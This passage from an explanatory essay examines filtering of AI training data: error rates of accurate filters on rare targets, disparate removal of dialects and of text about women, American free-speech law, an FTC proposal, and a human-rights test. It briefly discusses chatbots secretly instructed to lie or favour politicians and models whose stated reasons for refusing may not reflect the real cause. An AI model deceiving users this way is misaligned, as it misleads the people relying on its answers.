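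Developers can also aim for neutrality across a whole product or market. One approach gives all users similar answers whatever information the system has about them, and another gives each user a model that matches their leanings. A third relies on many models with different slants. These approaches conflict, so a company that claims to be neutral needs to say which kind of neutrality it means.

The opposite objection is that leaving the training text unfiltered also slants it. Reliable newspapers block AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones, and state media are usually free to copy, so a developer that filters nothing gets whatever balance the open web has. This is a good reason to add or reweight text but a weaker reason to delete positions from it. Adding and reweighting also involve judgement, but they leave the opposing case available to the model.

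Who makes the correction also matters. If one company chooses its sources badly, users can compare its model with a competitor's, but a government's correction can apply to every model at once. Competition still offers only limited protection, since only a few companies train leading models and they draw on much of the same web.

### How an accurate filter can mostly remove the wrong text

Even a filter with a well-defined target makes mistakes, and these are easy to underestimate when the target is rare. Suppose a collection has a million documents and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, contain dangerous know-how. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest removes 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8.7% of the documents it removes are dangerous, and it misses 50 that are.

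The general formula uses p for the share of documents that are targets, r for the share of targets that the filter catches, and f for the share of other documents that it wrongly flags:

Share of removed documents that were targets = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f) = 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.087

Even if the filter caught every target, the share of removed documents that are genuine targets would rise only to 9.1%. To raise that share to half, the developer would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 1% to just under 0.1%.

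A second filter can increase the share of removed material that is dangerous. If it checks everything the first one flags, has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 90% of what the pair removes will be dangerous, though the pair will catch only 90% of the dangerous material. Real filters tend to make similar mistakes, so the improvement is usually smaller.

The single filter removes only 1.1% of the collection, but its wrong flags tend to fall on text that resembles the target. If the million documents include 10,000 harmless ones about infectious disease, and 9,000 of the wrong flags fall there, the model loses 90% of those harmless documents. The developer might not notice the loss from a test of general knowledge.

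These calculations assume that someone can identify the target documents. Biologists will disagree about some documents, but they share methods for settling whether a procedure works. For a disputed viewpoint, there may be no agreed answer to measure errors against.

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 articles about an election and mark the misinformation. The first marks 100 articles and the second marks 60, including 40 that the first also marked. A filter that copies the first reviewer exactly has no errors by that reviewer's standard. By the second reviewer's standard, it misses a third of the misinformation, and 60% of what it removes is legitimate. Better software can't fix this, because the reviewers disagree about what counts as misinformation. Similarly, a company that reports 95% accuracy at removing "extreme" views has measured only how well its software agrees with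 the people who labelled the examples.

### Whose writing the filters removed

Filters can also affect some groups more than others without anyone intending it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a widely used English dataset made from Common Crawl. C4's developers had discarded every document containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them.

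The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded documents by topic and found that only 31% belonged to groups with largely sexual content. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation, including harmless ones about same-sex marriage.

The list removed 42% of documents that software classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The software learned these categories from the language of tweets and census data on where people posted them, so its labels reflect a document's vocabulary and don't identify its author. It may treat some words on the list as signs of a dialect, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, the gap is large, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists on web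 text.

A newer test found smaller effects that varied between filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of identifiable people each removed. They grouped people by gender and by whether their background was Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. The table shows five of the filters.

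| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A list of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| A profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality, judged by likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, judged by likeness to a set of selected web pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

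The C4 list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men. The losses are small partly because the researchers removed single sentences, whereas C4's developers discarded whole documents. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, but the quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. A developer that uses both kinds of filter could end up with a larger share of text about women than it started with. The counts also include text that was correctly removed, such as pornography that names its performers.

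These filters could change what a model learns about a subject such as same-sex marriage by removing text from the people it most affects, even though none of the filters had a political target.

### What American law allows

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. An American developer may therefore filter out dangerous know-how, left-wing opinions or anything else. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to include and exclude as protected expression, and developers argue that their own choices are protected too.

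A government that wants to impose a filter faces much stricter rules. Courts treat a law as content-based if it restricts speech because of its subject or message, and they normally uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest by narrow means. They almost never uphold viewpoint discrimination, where the government disfavours one side of a debate. A law requiring developers to remove instructions for making pathogens would therefore face a hard test but might pass it, while a law requiring them to remove criticism of vaccines would almost certainly fail.

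The government has more freedom when it spends money. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Government Funding and Free Speech* explains that in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government could fund family planning services on condition that the funded programme did not include abortion counselling. Oregon State University's *Speech and Expression* reprints a passage from a later case about arts grants, in which the Court tolerated vague criteria because the government was acting "as patron rather than as sovereign".

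The government may not use its money to control what a company says outside the work it pays for. Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order* takes this limit from *USAID v. Alliance for Open Society International*, a case about conditions on aid funding. The executive order therefore has a strong legal basis for telling agencies which answers to buy, but it would have a weaker one for requiring a vendor to change the model it sells to the public. A vendor may change its public model anyway, because training one model is cheaper than training two.

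In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, proposed a policy that extends beyond purchasing. Under its draft policy statement, a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. One example is a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company could avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect.

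The proposal is reasonable in part, since a company that advertises a truthful chatbot and secretly instructs it to lie is deceiving its customers. But Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argue in their *Comments* (2026) that it would make the FTC a judge of truth. They compare it to a rule requiring newspapers either to report what an agency considers accurate or to print a disclaimer about their ideology. The FTC would have no unaltered model to use for comparison, since choices made in post-training shape every useful chatbot. The groups add that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccine safety or climate science.

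The groups accept that the FTC can act against specific false claims about a product, as it did when a company overstated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. This suggests a workable limit, under which the FTC could punish a company for falsely denying that it had instructed its chatbot to favour a politician, without deciding whether the politician deserved favourable treatment.

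### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that it does, partly because people have a right to receive information whatever its source. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel, he gave the example of Aristotle, whom Americans have a right to read even though he has no First Amendment rights himself. Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and design guardrails.

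Others doubt that a developer means anything by a particular answer. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a case over a teenager's suicide. According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, the court drew on a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett to suggest that AI output may not reflect a person's expressive intent. The judge let the company invoke its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the question. OpenAI faces a similar dispute with the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University, who is suing the company, according to Law360.

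If AI output has no free-speech protection, a government could impose viewpoints much more easily. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology gives the example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders. Lyons (2026) explains in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that even with protection, the law can still punish companies for defamation and other unprotected speech.

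Megan Iorio of EPIC, another speaker on the panel, expects courts to find that some of a developer's decisions are expressive and many are not. Under that approach, a court might treat an instruction about how to discuss abortion as expression and a filter for laboratory protocols as a safety feature. The court would still need a way to distinguish expressive decisions from safety features, and it would face the hard cases again.

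Officials can also apply pressure without passing a rule. FIRE, a free-speech group, describes an official who said a chatbot's unflattering ranking of Donald Trump defied "objective facts". Nobody sued, but the threat of a lawsuit gave the company a reason to change the answer.

### The human-rights test

International human-rights law offers a standard that doesn't depend on whether a model's output counts as the company's speech, because it also protects the right to seek and receive information. The main text is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state that restricts expression has to meet three requirements:

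- Legality: a public rule defines the restriction precisely enough for people to know what it covers.
- Necessity: the restriction serves an accepted aim, such as national security, public health or the rights of others, and is needed to achieve it.
- Proportionality: the restriction is the least intrusive one that would work, and its cost is not excessive for the benefit.

A narrow filter for pathogen know-how could pass the test for speech restrictions in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because it serves public safety and specialists can define its target. It might still fail on proportionality if more than nine-tenths of what it removed was harmless and a second check would have saved most of that. China's ban on harming the nation's image does badly on every part of the test, since the wording is vague and protecting a government's reputation is not an accepted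 aim. The UN committee that interprets the covenant has also criticised laws that punish disrespect for officials or opinions about historical facts. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

False claims about vaccines fall in between. Public health is an accepted aim, so the test doesn't rule out a restriction at the start, whereas American law nearly does. But a model can usually answer a false claim with evidence, which is less intrusive than removing the claim, so a filter would probably fail on necessity or proportionality.

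The covenant binds only states. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, however, companies have a responsibility to respect these rights, even when local law conflicts with them. The Oversight Board applies this standard to AI developers but can't enforce it against them. Covering companies is the main advantage of the human-rights approach for data filtering, because most filters are a company's own decision, which the First Amendment doesn't restrict.

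### Publishing the criteria

Outsiders can't judge whether a filter is narrow or fair without knowing what it removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones rarely disclose the filtering software or its results. Google's report on its Gemini models, for example, mentioned removing harmful content in line with company policies.

Publishing a detailed list of the documents a safety filter removed would help someone trying to restore the dangerous knowledge. Developers have no comparable justification for keeping the details of a viewpoint filter secret. For a safety filter, a developer could publish the categories it removes, its rate of wrong flags for different subjects and groups, and examples of harmless text it removed, and let independent specialists inspect the rest.

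American law might also limit what a government can make companies disclose. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think requirements to reveal facts, such as training sources or an existing system prompt, could survive a legal challenge. A requirement that a company describe its own ideological aims probably wouldn't, because the company would have to characterise itself in the government's terms. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts, but disclosed prompts can't reveal a slant that comes from training.

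### Notices and government requests

The Oversight Board recommends telling users when a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and naming the country and the rule. This is straightforward for output blocking, because the software can record which rule it applied. It is much harder for a refusal learned in post-training, because the model's explanation may have nothing to do with the actual cause.

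When a developer filters training data, users see no refusal that would tell them something was withheld, and the model can't point out facts it never learned. The developer could put a short list of withheld subjects in the system prompt so that the model can warn users that its knowledge of a subject such as virology is incomplete.

The Board also wants companies to disclose government requests that affect a model at any stage, from training to release, and to publish a policy for requests that conflict with human rights. Meta, Google and X already publish figures on government requests to remove content. Disclosing requests that affect models could reveal a demand to suppress the *Courier*'s story, but not a restriction that nobody requested. In Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want*, a member of the Board says that inadequate checks by companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain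 many of the effects the Board found. Companies would have to test for these effects, which the Board recommends doing throughout development.

When a country's law requires social media companies to remove a post, they sometimes hide it only from users in that country. An AI developer can do the same with output blocking, but not with data filtering or post-training, which change the model for everyone who uses it. A company that has to obey a repressive law would therefore do less harm abroad by blocking answers locally than by changing the weights.

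Calvert (2026) argues in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the Board's findings deserve more attention than the FTC's concerns, because all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. That is a fair comparison of the evidence. The two bodies nevertheless agree that users should know when someone has steered an answer, but differ over whether a government agency should decide what counts as steering.

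### Access for people with a good reason

A developer can also restrict dangerous knowledge to users who need it, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. Modular training could make this cheaper. Mill considered a similar problem with poisons, which have legitimate uses. He preferred labels and a register of buyers to a ban, and objected that always requiring a doctor's certificate would make it expensive or impossible to buy poisons for those uses.

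Vetting reduces the harm from a safety filter's mistakes, since a vetted vaccine researcher can still get text that the filter wrongly removed. It would be a poor remedy for a viewpoint filter. Voters have as much reason as any specialist to hear the case against a minister, and making them apply for permission would give officials a list of people interested in hearing it.

Someone has to decide who qualifies for access, and large institutions will prove their credentials more easily than independent researchers or people in poorer countries. A historian studying the Sverdlovsk leak may have no laboratory to vouch for her, and the government she is investigating may influence who gets access. Giving everyone the political and medical records and restricting only the technical passages would serve her better than a permit, but someone would first have to read the documents and separate out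 those passages.
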